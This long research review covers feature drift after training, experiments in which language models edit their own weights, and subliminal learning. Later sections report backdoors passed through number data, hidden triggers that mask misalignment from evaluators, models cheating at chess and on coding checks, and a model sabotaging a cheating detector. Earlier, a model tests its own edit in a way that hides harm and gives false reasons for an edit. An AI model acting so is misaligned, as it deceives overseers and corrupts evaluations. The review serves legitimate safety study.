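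The list also depends on the type of SAE. When Du and colleagues trained several types on the same data, the features that the model's training had strengthened most matched only loosely between types that allow few active features. Their directions had an average cosine of about 0.30, compared with 1 for a perfect match and about 0.05 for random directions. With every type, formatting features grew and content features shrank, so that conclusion is more reliable than any claim about feature 4974.

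The results also depend on which tokens are measured. Du and colleagues measured drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they could have missed a large change in a feature that appears only when the model detects a mistake halfway through a solution. In the chat model, 40% of the features that seemed new were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Copying the chat model's hidden states into the base model at those markers alone brought the base model's predictions about as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the features at every token.

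Looking at a late layer probably favours formatting, because the model settles on its next token in the last layers. The residual stream is a running sum, so a change made at layer 6 is still in it at layer 27, along with the later layers' responses to it. Drift would therefore grow somewhat with depth even if training had altered every layer equally. Du and colleagues report that the largest drift grew from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, and conclude that training mostly affects the end of the network. The tiny changes spread across nearly all the weights fit an equal effect on every layer at least as well.

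It is also unclear how far the results extend to larger models. Du and colleagues saw the same kinds of formatting feature grow in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their ablations in those models were inconclusive. Minder and colleagues worked mainly with a model of about 2 billion parameters and only with its middle layer. Venhoff and colleagues studied models with up to 32 billion parameters, which is still well below the size of the leading commercial models. All the reinforcement learning that Du, Venhoff and their colleagues examined also relied on answer keys or other outside checks, so it doesn't show what happens inside a model that trains on its own votes.

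A shared dictionary can also miss a feature that training created, which is what it is meant to detect. Suppose a new feature appears only in the last 3 of 13 checkpoints, and in only 1% of the examples there. It is then present in about 0.23% of the states on which the SAE trains. The SAE learns features that reduce its total reconstruction error, so it may never learn one this rare. The new feature would then remain in the part of the states that the SAE doesn't explain, or would look like a slight shift in several old features.

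Even a perfect dictionary of the model's features wouldn't be enough to determine whether the model had gained an ability. A model could learn to solve a new kind of problem by using old features in a new order, and a new feature might only recognise a new answer format.

Researchers can more easily test for features the dictionary misses by training a model on a task that requires features they know in advance, then checking whether the method finds them. Du and colleagues announce a synthetic benchmark of this kind, but their paper contains no results from it.

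## Can a model improve itself by editing its own weights?

A language model can improve itself by editing its own weights. In November 2026, three teams published experiments in which a model did this. A small model that rarely finished its answers improved the most, mainly because the edits stopped it from repeating itself. Two larger models gained between 1 and 7 percentage points. Much of the success came from trying many edits and keeping the best. It often isn't clear why an edit helped, even when it changed only a few numbers.

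### An edit that stopped a loop

The work began with one model editing another. On November 2, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba. The small model tended to repeat the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens per answer.

Astra could read the weights, run Python and use up to 50 forward passes, which run the model on practice problems without computing gradients. According to the summary in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), Astra traced the looping to one direction that layers 15 and 19 wrote into the hidden state, and subtracted this direction from 64 columns of a weight matrix in each layer. The edit changed 131,072 weights (1,024 per column), or 0.016% of the model. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to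 the Russian news site Инк.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The share of MATH-500 answers that the model finished rose by 60 percentage points, and the share it got right rose by 40. The whole gain would follow if two thirds of the newly finished answers were right, so this is elicitation, and the model didn't have to learn any maths.

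Astra did not have the same success with Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report on the post, explains that this model's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra weren't caused by a single local fault that an edit could remove.

The experiment also provides little evidence about self-improvement, because Astra edited models thousands of times smaller than itself, as Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* points out.

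### Settings that do much the same job

A model's users can break loops without touching its weights, by raising the sampling temperature T. The model gives every possible next token a score, and

probability of a token is proportional to e^(score / T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the one that continues the loop has a 99% chance at a temperature of 1. Doubling the temperature lowers this to 91%. The chance of repeating a 50-token sentence exactly then falls from 61% to under 1%. Halving every token's score has the same effect as doubling the temperature, so editing the weights to shrink all the scores by the same factor is equivalent to raising the temperature.

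Kundu gave the Qwen model to Claude Opus 5.5, which found edits of this kind. Claude raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 51.4% with 10 forward passes, 55.2% with 25 and 58.1% with 50. Every edit acted at the model's output. Claude rescaled the final normalisation, which raises the effective temperature, and changed the scores of two tokens, "Wait" and the marker that ends the model's thinking. The rescaling alone raised the MATH-500 score to about 21% or 22%, which is roughly a third of the gain, and accounted for nearly all of the improvement on IFEval. On Gemma 3 270M, none of Claude's edits helped either.

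The software that runs a model can usually adjust the temperature and the scores of chosen tokens, so these settings could probably reproduce most of Claude's edit, which did better than Astra's. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) also cites an analysis by Curtis Pyke in which the gain from Astra's edit shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

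The MIT team's sampling settings did account for the problem, though, and included a penalty on tokens that had already appeared. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used the same settings in its own tests, and the model still failed to finish about 90% of its answers.

### A model that edits a copy of itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Qwen3.5-27B edit the weights of a second copy, while the first copy stayed unchanged. The software blocked all gradients and optimisers, whereas SEAL uses gradient steps to apply a model's self-edits to its weights.

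The model received its graded answers to practice problems. It could run Python code up to 200 times to read and replace its weights, and use 20 forward passes to answer practice problems or read its hidden states. The software blocked edits to the final normalisation and the output layer, and edits that only rescaled a whole block of weights, which ruled out a disguised change of temperature.

One of the tools weakens what a layer writes in a chosen direction. If W is a matrix that writes into the hidden state and u is a direction of length 1, the new matrix is

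W − αuuᵀW

For an input x, the old matrix produces Wx, whose strength along u is uᵀWx. The new matrix removes a fraction α of that strength. If the old output is (5, 2.5) and u is (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 5. With α = 0.05, the edit reduces the strength by 0.25, and the output becomes (4.85, 2.3). With α = 1, the edit is the ablation that interpretability researchers use, except that it stays in the weights.

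To check an edit, the model could run a paired test, in which the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds:

change = average over problems of (share right after the edit − share right before)

Both versions attempt the same problems, so neither gets an easier set. The test also includes a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the per-problem score changes divided by the square root of the number of problems.

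In one session, the answer limit was 4,096 tokens and 80.5% of the model's answers hit it. Almost all the answers it finished were right, so it tried to make itself stop sooner. It found a direction in layer 56 of 64 that separated finished from unfinished answers, and weakened that direction. This made things worse, and in one test the edit turned six right answers wrong and corrected one. After eight forward passes without success, the model tried layer 8. It took the difference between the average hidden states of 20 unfinished and 20 finished answers, and removed 5% of that direction from the layer's two output matrices.

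In three paired tests of this edit, more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, by 4 to 2, 6 to 5 and 14 to 4. If the answers are independent, an edit equally likely to fix or break an answer would do at least as well as 14 to 4 about 1.5% of the time, and at least as well as 6 to 5 half the time. On 490 held-out problems, with eight answers each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

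### Longer answers and small edits

The held-out test allowed 16,384 tokens per answer, four times the limit in the session. At the shorter limit, the edit had raised accuracy on practice problems from 22.4% to 29.6%. At the longer limit, the unedited model already scored 57.2% on the held-out problems, and most of the edit's 7-point gain disappeared. The comparison is rough because the two sets of problems differ and the model had used some of the practice problems to find its edit. Even so, giving the model more tokens to finish its answers seems to have helped far more than the edit did.

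A longer limit might also replace the stronger edits, depending on how the loops end. On one held-out problem, the unedited model repeated the same sentence 549 times before it ran out of tokens. If each repetition gave it a 0.1% chance of breaking out, it would escape within 549 repetitions 42% of the time, and doubling the limit would raise this to 67%. An edit that raised the chance per repetition to 0.5% would let it escape 94% of the time within the original limit. A longer limit would help less if each repetition made the next one more likely. Running the edited and unedited models at several much longer limits would show whether the gap between them closes.

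### Eight sessions and three edits

As a safeguard, Fan and colleagues then had the software test each edit once before the model submitted it, using practice problems the session couldn't otherwise use. In eight such sessions, the model withdrew its edit five times and submitted it three times. The second session's edit raised accuracy on the held-out problems by 4.0 points, and the eighth session's raised it by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. Both gains are far too large to be sampling luck.

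The paper's abstract reports that the model's "accuracy only rises" over the eight sessions. This is true of the version in use, because each new edit replaced the previous one. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. The 6.6-point gain came from a single edit to the original model. If all three edits beat the original model, their accuracies would be in rising order one time in six by chance.

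The best edit, which was also the simplest, added 0.5 to the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer. These layers keep a running memory of the text, and the bias helps determine how quickly that memory fades. With the edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens. The average gain over all eight sessions, including the five that changed nothing, was between 1.3 and 2.2 points. That average is a better guide to what one more session would bring than the gain from the best edit.

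Smaller models from the same family failed. Only about a tenth of the 2-billion-parameter model's coding effort produced code that ran, and it never edited its weights. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models added random noise to their weights. The 4-billion model solved nothing in its own tests after its edits, yet it kept making more and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion model tested its edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the test couldn't detect a drop in accuracy. It submitted the edit, and its held-out accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

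Fan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to rewrite its own weights emerges with scale. However, they ran only one session per task with each smaller model, and those models failed mostly because they didn't run a sensible experiment. Ling and colleagues got large gains from an even smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by having a fixed program test its edits and reject the bad ones.

### Repairing deliberate damage

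An edit may fail because the model is a poor editor or because there is nothing to fix. To distinguish these cases, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers with 200 times the spread of the originals. Each row sets one entry of the layer's output to the hidden state, so eight entries received huge random values, and the copy solved none of the problems it was given.

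The undamaged model then had to repair the copy, with only the information that some values were corrupt. It first identified the earliest layers as the source of the damage, but its edits there failed. It then calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight in each matrix. This ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no higher than 162 in any other output matrix. The model capped every weight in the damaged matrix at 15 times the median, and did the same in 19 other matrices it had flagged as possibly corrupt.

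| Version | Accuracy on 200 held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0.0% |
| After the model's whole repair | 33.0% |
| After its change to the damaged matrix alone | 55.0% |

The repaired copy also recovered on images, reaching 83% of the original's accuracy across six tests, although the model had worked only with text problems. The capped values are unrelated to the original ones, but keeping the eight entries from overwhelming everything else was enough for the copy to recover.

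This is the clearest case of an edit that worked for the reason the model gave. But the damage was easy to find, since looking for the largest weights would have been enough. The model also changed the 19 healthy matrices, which lowered the score by 22 points, so it hadn't identified the one damaged matrix as the whole problem.

### Edits that build on earlier edits

In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), Zhang and Li describe SELFWRITE, a system in which gains can accumulate over generations, and test it on Qwen3.8-27B. In each generation, the current model answers 500 new maths problems four times each and studies its answers. Eight separate sessions of the model then each write a program that builds a low-rank change to the weights, at most 10% as large as the matrix it alters. The software tests all eight changes on another 500 problems that the model never sees. If the best one beats the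 current model, the software merges it into the weights, and the merged model writes the next edits.

| Model | Accuracy on the gate | Accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.95% | 76.30% |
| After generation 1 | 75.15% | not reported |
| After generation 2 | 75.65% | not reported |
| After generation 3 | 75.75% | not reported |
| After generation 4 | 76.45% | not reported |
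| After generation 5 | 76.45% | 77.75% |

The model ended up with four edits, and no edit in the fifth generation improved it further. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose by 1.45 points, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The share of held-out problems it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 82.6% to 84.8%.

Choosing the edit with the best gate score out of eight favors edits that scored well by luck. The published scores suggest that sampling noise moves a score on 500 problems by about 0.4 points. Even if all 40 candidates had no effect, the highest score among them would still have been about 0.9 points above average. That would explain why the gain was 2.5 points on the gate but only 1.45 on the held-out problems. By the same estimate, the held-out gain has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so it is probably real but could be very small.

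SELFWRITE is recursive in that each edited model writes the next edit. But the gate gains of 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points show no sign that the models got better at editing. The first edit may also have produced most of the improvement, which can't be checked without held-out scores for the versions in between. People wrote the editing procedure, which never changed, and the prompt suggested the typical edit, which was to find a direction that separates wrong from right answers and remove it.

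Ling and colleagues tested whether it matters that the model doing the editing also changes. In Self-WSP, Qwen3.5-0.8B edits its own weights, then uses the edited weights both to solve problems and to propose the next edit. In the comparison version, the original model did all the editing. On average, the two versions performed about equally well.

Further rounds helped mainly the luckiest runs. The best GSM8K model rose from 28.7% to 62.2% over eight more rounds, and one MATH-500 model ended at 32.2%. To see what normally happens, the team picked some of the continued runs in advance and tested them whatever the outcome. On GSM8K, these gained little after the fourth round, and the best of them fell from 53.3% to 51.6%. Of the three on MATH-500, one gained three points over its last eight rounds, one ended where it had started, and one dropped from 28.4% to 23.4%.

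### Search or understanding?

Self-WSP gives the small model a list of its 318 editable blocks of weights. The model picks one or two, sees some of their values and statistics, and proposes a change. A program tries the change on two batches of practice problems and keeps it if the model gets more of them right. People supply the answer key and write the rules for keeping an edit, so the model contributes only the proposals.

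The model's proposals show little understanding. Of the 11,580 it made, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or rescaled a whole block, which the instructions forbade. The first layer received 62% of the valid edits when the list ran in layer order, but 2.9% when the order was random. The model often took its numbers straight from the statistics it was shown.

Most of the gain in the best GSM8K model that started from the original weights came from one such edit. After reading that some first-layer weights averaged −1.979, the model added that number to them and multiplied 16 other weights by it. It wrote that somebody had multiplied weights by −1.9795 by mistake and that it was undoing this, although undoing a multiplication requires dividing. Correct answers still rose from 12 to 78 on one practice batch of 128 problems and from 20 to 87 on the other. For another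 edit that was kept, the model's full explanation was "The cost of one chair is $11", a line from its own answer to a practice problem.

To see whether these edits were better than chance, Ling and colleagues also tried random edits and retested both edits that Astra had made to this model. The table shows the best test scores.

| Change to Qwen3.5-0.8B | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 7.0% |
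| Best single random edit out of 352 | 22.3% | 14.0% |
| Astra's simpler edit, which sets 256 columns to zero | 22.0% | 13.8% |
| Random search | 32.8% | no gain |
| Self-editing, list in random order | 31.9% | 22.0% |
| Self-editing, list in layer order | 61.0% | 24.7% |
| Self-editing, continued for more rounds | 62.2% | 32.2% |
| Astra's main edit, which removes a direction | 66.9% | 49.5% |

On GSM8K, random search did as well as self-editing under the same conditions. On MATH-500, it found no improvement with the same number of tries, but reached 13.6% with about 70% more tries. So the small model's proposals were somewhat better than random ones. The team hasn't yet run random search with the list in layer order, the setup where self-editing did best. Much of the advantage in that setup may come from the list happening to start with a sensitive layer.

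Selection among runs adds to this. Each of the top scores for self-editing comes from the best three of 12 or 24 runs. The team also picked six runs per test in advance. With the list in layer order, these gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500, about half as much as the best runs. Selection within a run also matters, because the practice batches are small. With the list in random order, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit made the model worse on separate problems.

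Astra's simpler edit did no better than the best of 352 random changes, but its main edit far outperformed every random edit. Astra computed the main edit's direction from the model's activity, which random sampling couldn't imitate. This is good evidence that Astra's analysis found something real. But Astra also had 50 forward passes to check its ideas, so search and understanding probably both contributed.

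*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit can raise a benchmark score because the model searched well. In the paper's experiment, a model had to describe what a network did from its weights alone, without running any code. The model's answers looked like simple arithmetic on nearby weights combined with prior guesses.

### Networks that models write from scratch

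Understanding is much easier to show when a model writes a whole network. At MIT, Astra used a single reply and no tools to write a network with 20,486 weights that plays a simple version of the video game Breakout. The network scored 517. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, repeated this three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They didn't rerun the Qwen edit.

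The MIT network has only 815 nonzero weights. Some of its units track the ball's direction, others predict where it will land, and a second layer moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues asked two models to translate one of Astra's Breakout networks into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. People can say what these weights are for because Astra designed a program first and then expressed it as weights.

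*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using unpublished games. It also examined 21 language-task models whose weights Singh and colleagues had written rather than trained, and found that 99% of their parameters were exactly zero. Kundu found that every small controller Claude wrote or repaired followed a known textbook method. One of Claude's repairs raised a network's success rate at driving a car up a hill from 0% to 100%.

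This skill doesn't extend far beyond tasks with a known program. Goworek and colleagues had Astra write a network to recognise handwritten digits. The network got 49.6% right, compared with 82.0% for a method that compares each image with the average image of each digit and 96.7% for a trained network of the same design. There is no short program for recognising handwritten digits, or for most of what a language model learns.

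Reading trained weights is also difficult. On three games that Goworek and colleagues designed or added, Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. A simple plot of the first layer also shows where things are. In another test, Astra had to pick which of two small language models the researchers had poisoned to write gibberish after a trigger word. It succeeded in all 10 attempts when the poisoning lasted throughout training, but it never identified the trigger.

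*WeightBench* (2026) is a standard test of these skills, covering reading, fixing and writing weights. It sets fixed limits on how much a model may edit and how much computing it may use, because a model with unlimited tries could succeed by brute force. *WeightBench* concludes that models can write working control networks from scratch, but lack the precision to patch or compress large language models without causing severe damage elsewhere.

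### Known numbers, unknown reasons

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes billions of tiny weight changes, and nobody can say what each one is for. A direct edit looks easier to understand, because it is a short program that a person can read and every changed weight is known. One Self-WSP model went from 7.0% to 24.2% on MATH-500 after an edit to 16 numbers that set how quickly the first layer forgets.

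The edits on that list caused the higher score, because the edited and original models differ in nothing else. But these sixteen numbers are in the first layer, so they affect everything the later layers compute, for every token. To explain why the model stops looping, researchers would have to trace these effects through the network, just as they would after training.

Nearly any edit that disrupts looping without wrecking the model will help, so a successful edit doesn't show what caused the looping. Astra removed a direction from two layers in the second half of the network. Claude adjusted the output. The small model changed its own first layer for a reason that made no sense, and the best random edit on GSM8K multiplied 4,096 weights by −2. All four edits raised the same model's scores. Ling and colleagues found that accuracy across their edited models fell almost in a straight line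 as the share of unfinished answers rose.

The edits that change forgetting have opposite effects. The best edit by Fan and colleagues' model raised the time-step bias, which makes the linear-attention layers forget faster. The small model's best single edit on GSM8K lowered a related setting in its first layer, which should make that layer forget more slowly. Both edits could help, since the models differ in size and the edits change different layers. But the idea that a model loops because it remembers its last sentence too well would explain only the first edit.

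A proposed explanation for why an edit works has to predict something beyond the score. If a direction in layer 8 makes the model go on too long, strengthening it should produce more unfinished answers, and removing random directions of the same size should have little effect. The edit also shouldn't help models that already finish their answers, and it didn't help Gemma, which does. In the repair experiment, Fan and colleagues could check the explanation directly because they had introduced the fault themselves.

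## Can training change a model in ways its scores do not show?

Training can change a model in ways its scores don't show. Some models began to favor owls after training on lists of numbers, and others began giving malicious advice after training to write insecure code. Tests of number sequences or coding would have missed these changes. Comparing a model's hidden states before and after training can reveal them, but most of the evidence for this comes from models that researchers altered on purpose.

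A model uses the same weights for every task, so an update that improves its maths also slightly alters how it gives advice. Suppose training raises a model's maths score but also makes it give dangerous advice in 1 of every 500 conversations. The maths test would not detect the dangerous advice, and even a safety test of 100 conversations would miss it 82% of the time.

### A preference passed on through numbers

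In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model (the student) picks up a trait from another (the teacher) by training on data the teacher wrote, even though the data is unrelated to the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A teacher model is instructed to love cats and think about them all the time, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A fresh copy of the same base model then trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the instruction. When researchers ask this copy for its favourite animal, it often names cats.

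For owls, Cloud and colleagues raised the share of such answers from 12% to more than 60% in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no comparable effect.

Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that students of a malicious teacher gave more unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that in another version, a student trained on the teacher's filtered step-by-step reasoning also became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

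Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that the filters may have missed some related content. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers can't identify which trait they came from better than chance. An experiment by Cloud's team also counts against Hickok's objection. When they shuffled the numbers across answers, every number remained but the effect shrank sharply, so individual numbers with an obvious meaning can't have been the main cause.

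### Why matching one output changes others

The theoretical argument is easiest to follow in a small network that reads handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses one with some extra outputs besides the ten for the digits. The teacher trains only on digits, but this also changes its extra outputs, because they depend on the same earlier layers. The student trains without any digits, learning to copy the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, and afterwards it reads digits much better than chance.

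Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight, w, then doubles the result to get its digit output and triples it to get its extra output. The teacher and student both start with w = 1. Learning digits moves the teacher's w to 1.5, so for an input of 1 its extra output rises from 3 to 4.5. If w is the only weight that can change, a student that learns to match that extra output must also move w to 1.5, which makes its digit output 3, the same as the teacher's.

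Suppose the student came from a different random start and multiplies by −3 where the teacher multiplies by 3. To copy the teacher's extra output of 4.5, it has to move w to −1.5, which changes its digit output to −3 and makes it worse at digits.

With many weights, let Δ be the teacher's weights minus the student's, and let J be the matrix of slopes that gives how much each output changes with each weight. If the two models are close together, a gradient step with step size η on the squared difference between their outputs is roughly

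student's step ≈ η × JᵀJΔ

Multiplying this step by Δ shows whether it points towards the teacher:

Δ · (student's step) ≈ η × |JΔ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. But if the teacher's trait has no effect on the outputs in the training data, JΔ is zero and the student learns nothing from them. The approximation also requires that the teacher and student start from the same point and change only slightly. Li and colleagues extend the argument to many steps, where changes learned from other examples can partly counteract the transfer.

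### How much the two models must share

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference passed between copies of one base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Later work found exceptions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models from the Pythia family, which let them vary the starting weights and the order of the pre-training data separately. They counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did.

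| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect therefore does not require a shared starting point, but in these models it is far stronger with one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the student had been trained for so long that its general language ability had declined, and that decline would be easy to notice in practice.

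The Pythia models also differ from larger ones in which features of the data transmit the preference. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. The order of the numbers seems to matter more in the larger chat models that other teams studied. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites work in which paraphrasing the data also destroyed the signal, so rewriting a teacher's text might be a useful precaution.

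Traits may pass between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed on positive sentiment about Catholicism, Stalin and Ronald Reagan under some conditions. Ordinary text can contain more hints that any model can pick up than numbers can.

Filtering text can't help when the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student writes text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. No text mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities still covered the word "bear". In a related experiment, transfer dropped sharply when the researchers removed animal names from the loss.

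### Skills, triggers and cheating

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line instruction can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complicated traits transfer too. In each experiment, the teacher and student came from the same Qwen model.

The first teacher had learned to count letters in lists of words. Its student trained on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, and the student's accuracy at counting rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In a slightly weaker version of the experiment, accuracy rose to 44.1%, while a control student that trained on the base model's answers to the same requests stayed at 26.6%.

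Another teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names from the teacher's training data, and never on prompts with men's names or no name. A hidden rule like this is called a backdoor. A test with no women's names in its prompts would not detect it.

In the third experiment, models played against a chess program so strong that they could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The researchers steered a teacher to cheat and had it write number sequences. Students trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the base model and at most 7.3% for students of other teachers.

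Dubiński and colleagues also tried to pass on an ability that the base model couldn't have had. They made a small neural network with random weights and trained the teacher to predict its four outputs from its four inputs. The student saw only word lists and answers to unrelated requests, with every digit removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for the best straight-line formula. The base model rarely even answered in the right format.

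This is unusually good evidence that training can add an ability, because the function didn't exist during pre-training. But the student learned the function only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities. Training on the teacher's written words taught it only the answer format.

### Inside the student

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that student models mostly learn one direction in the hidden states. They calculated the difference between the teacher's average hidden state with its instruction and without it. Training on the instructed teacher's numbers moved the student's hidden states in nearly the same direction as this difference, while training on ordinary numbers barely moved them that way.

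They then removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, and its students hardly acquired the trait. Adding the student's learned direction to the untrained model produced the trait. Resetting the student to its original value along that direction removed more than half of the trait. This explanation therefore does well on all three tests of a causal explanation, though it leaves part of the effect unexplained.

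Similarity between two directions can be misleading because many instructions shift a model's hidden states in similar ways. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the students' shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with their teachers' directions, but the six teachers' directions were nearly identical. After the researchers subtracted what the teachers in each category had in common, each student's shift was still closest to its own teacher's direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.31 compared with −0.15 for the other teachers.

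A single direction explains the more complicated skills less well. Dubiński and colleagues trained a single direction to imitate the random network, and it did as well as the student on whole-number inputs. When they added 0.5 to every input, the share of the variation that the direction explained fell from 39% to 11%, while the share that the student explained fell only from 38% to 29%.

### Traits that a test can miss

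A student model, trained on a teacher model's output, can pick up a trait that appears only under certain conditions. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured wolves. Every training example included the standard opening instruction that tells the model it is Qwen. When the test included the same instruction, wolves appeared in 50.4% of the student's answers about favourite animals. Without it, they appeared in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% before training.

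Switching on the trained adapter only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA, since it also disappeared when they trained all the weights.

That last finding has not held up. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, Feng (2026) tuned the learning rate for each type of training and used up to a million examples. Full training then passed on the trait too, so the earlier failures came partly from having too little data.

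Feng also found that the usual test can detect a change late. In one run, the student almost never named cats as its favourite animal for the first thousand steps, then suddenly began to. The probability it gave to the word "cat" had been rising smoothly from the start, but the sampling settings discarded unlikely tokens, so the change did not appear in its answers until "cat" was likely enough to be kept.

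### What this means for a model's own data

A model that trains on its own text is both teacher and learner, so the two share starting weights. The theory suggests this is less dangerous than the shared weights might imply. If teacher and learner are identical, Δ is zero, and copying the teacher's outputs does not push the model in any direction on average. For such a push to occur, something must differ between writing the data and training on it.

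Self-training often introduces such a difference. A developer might have the latest version write data and then train a fresh copy of the base model on it. Or the model might write the data under an instruction that is absent during training, as the teacher did in the cat experiment. In either case, the trained model could learn unrelated habits along with the task.

Selecting the data can also do it. Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe a method that starts with ordinary pairs of better and worse answers. It keeps the pairs for which a hidden instruction, such as to love owls, most increases the model's preference for the better answer:

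score = preference with the instruction − preference without it

Each preference is the log-probability of the better answer minus that of the worse one. After Feng trained a small OLMo model on the top 5% of pairs, it mentioned owls more often in its stories. A self-rewarding model also selects among answers, so an undetected bias in its judgements might shape its training data in a similar way, though these experiments don't test this.

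These studies also don't show that ordinary synthetic data is full of hidden traits. The researchers deliberately gave their teacher models strong traits, and the student models usually ended up with weaker versions. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and say they have not established how much this matters in commercial training. The danger is greatest when a developer already has a misaligned model and relies on a text filter to make its output safe.

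### Narrow training, broad effects

Training on data with flaws that any reader could see can also change a model broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserts security holes without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

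In one control, the code was just as insecure, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. That training didn't make the model broadly misaligned. The broad misalignment apparently came from training the model to deceive users, not from the insecure code itself. Syla and Li suggest that this training moved the model in a general "malicious" direction that affects many kinds of answer.

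The researchers could also hide the change. When the examples contained insecure code only after a trigger phrase, the model was misaligned only when that phrase appeared. An evaluator who didn't know the phrase would have seen a normal model.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare hidden states before and after fine-tuning and found several features that had become more active. The most important, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active on text in the voice of morally questionable characters.

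Steering the original model towards this feature made it give malicious answers, and steering misaligned models away from it made them behave better. The feature's strength also helped predict which fine-tuned models would be misaligned. In some models trained on a mix of correct and incorrect answers, the feature became stronger before the behavioural test detected any misalignment.

This is some of the best evidence that inspection can reveal a change that a test does not detect. It also resembles elicitation, because the base model had learned about such characters from human text and fine-tuning made it act like one. That may be why a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore normal behaviour.

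### After a model learns to cheat

Many training programs contain tests that a model can cheat, whereas a company is unlikely to keep training a commercial model on insecure code by mistake for long. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this kind of cheating in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways to cheat, partly by training it on documents that described them. They then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic had used in earlier training and knew could be cheated. One trick was to end the program early with an exit code that the checker counted as success.

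The model learned to cheat, so its reward rose. At about the same time, it got worse on tests of behaviour that training had not targeted. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

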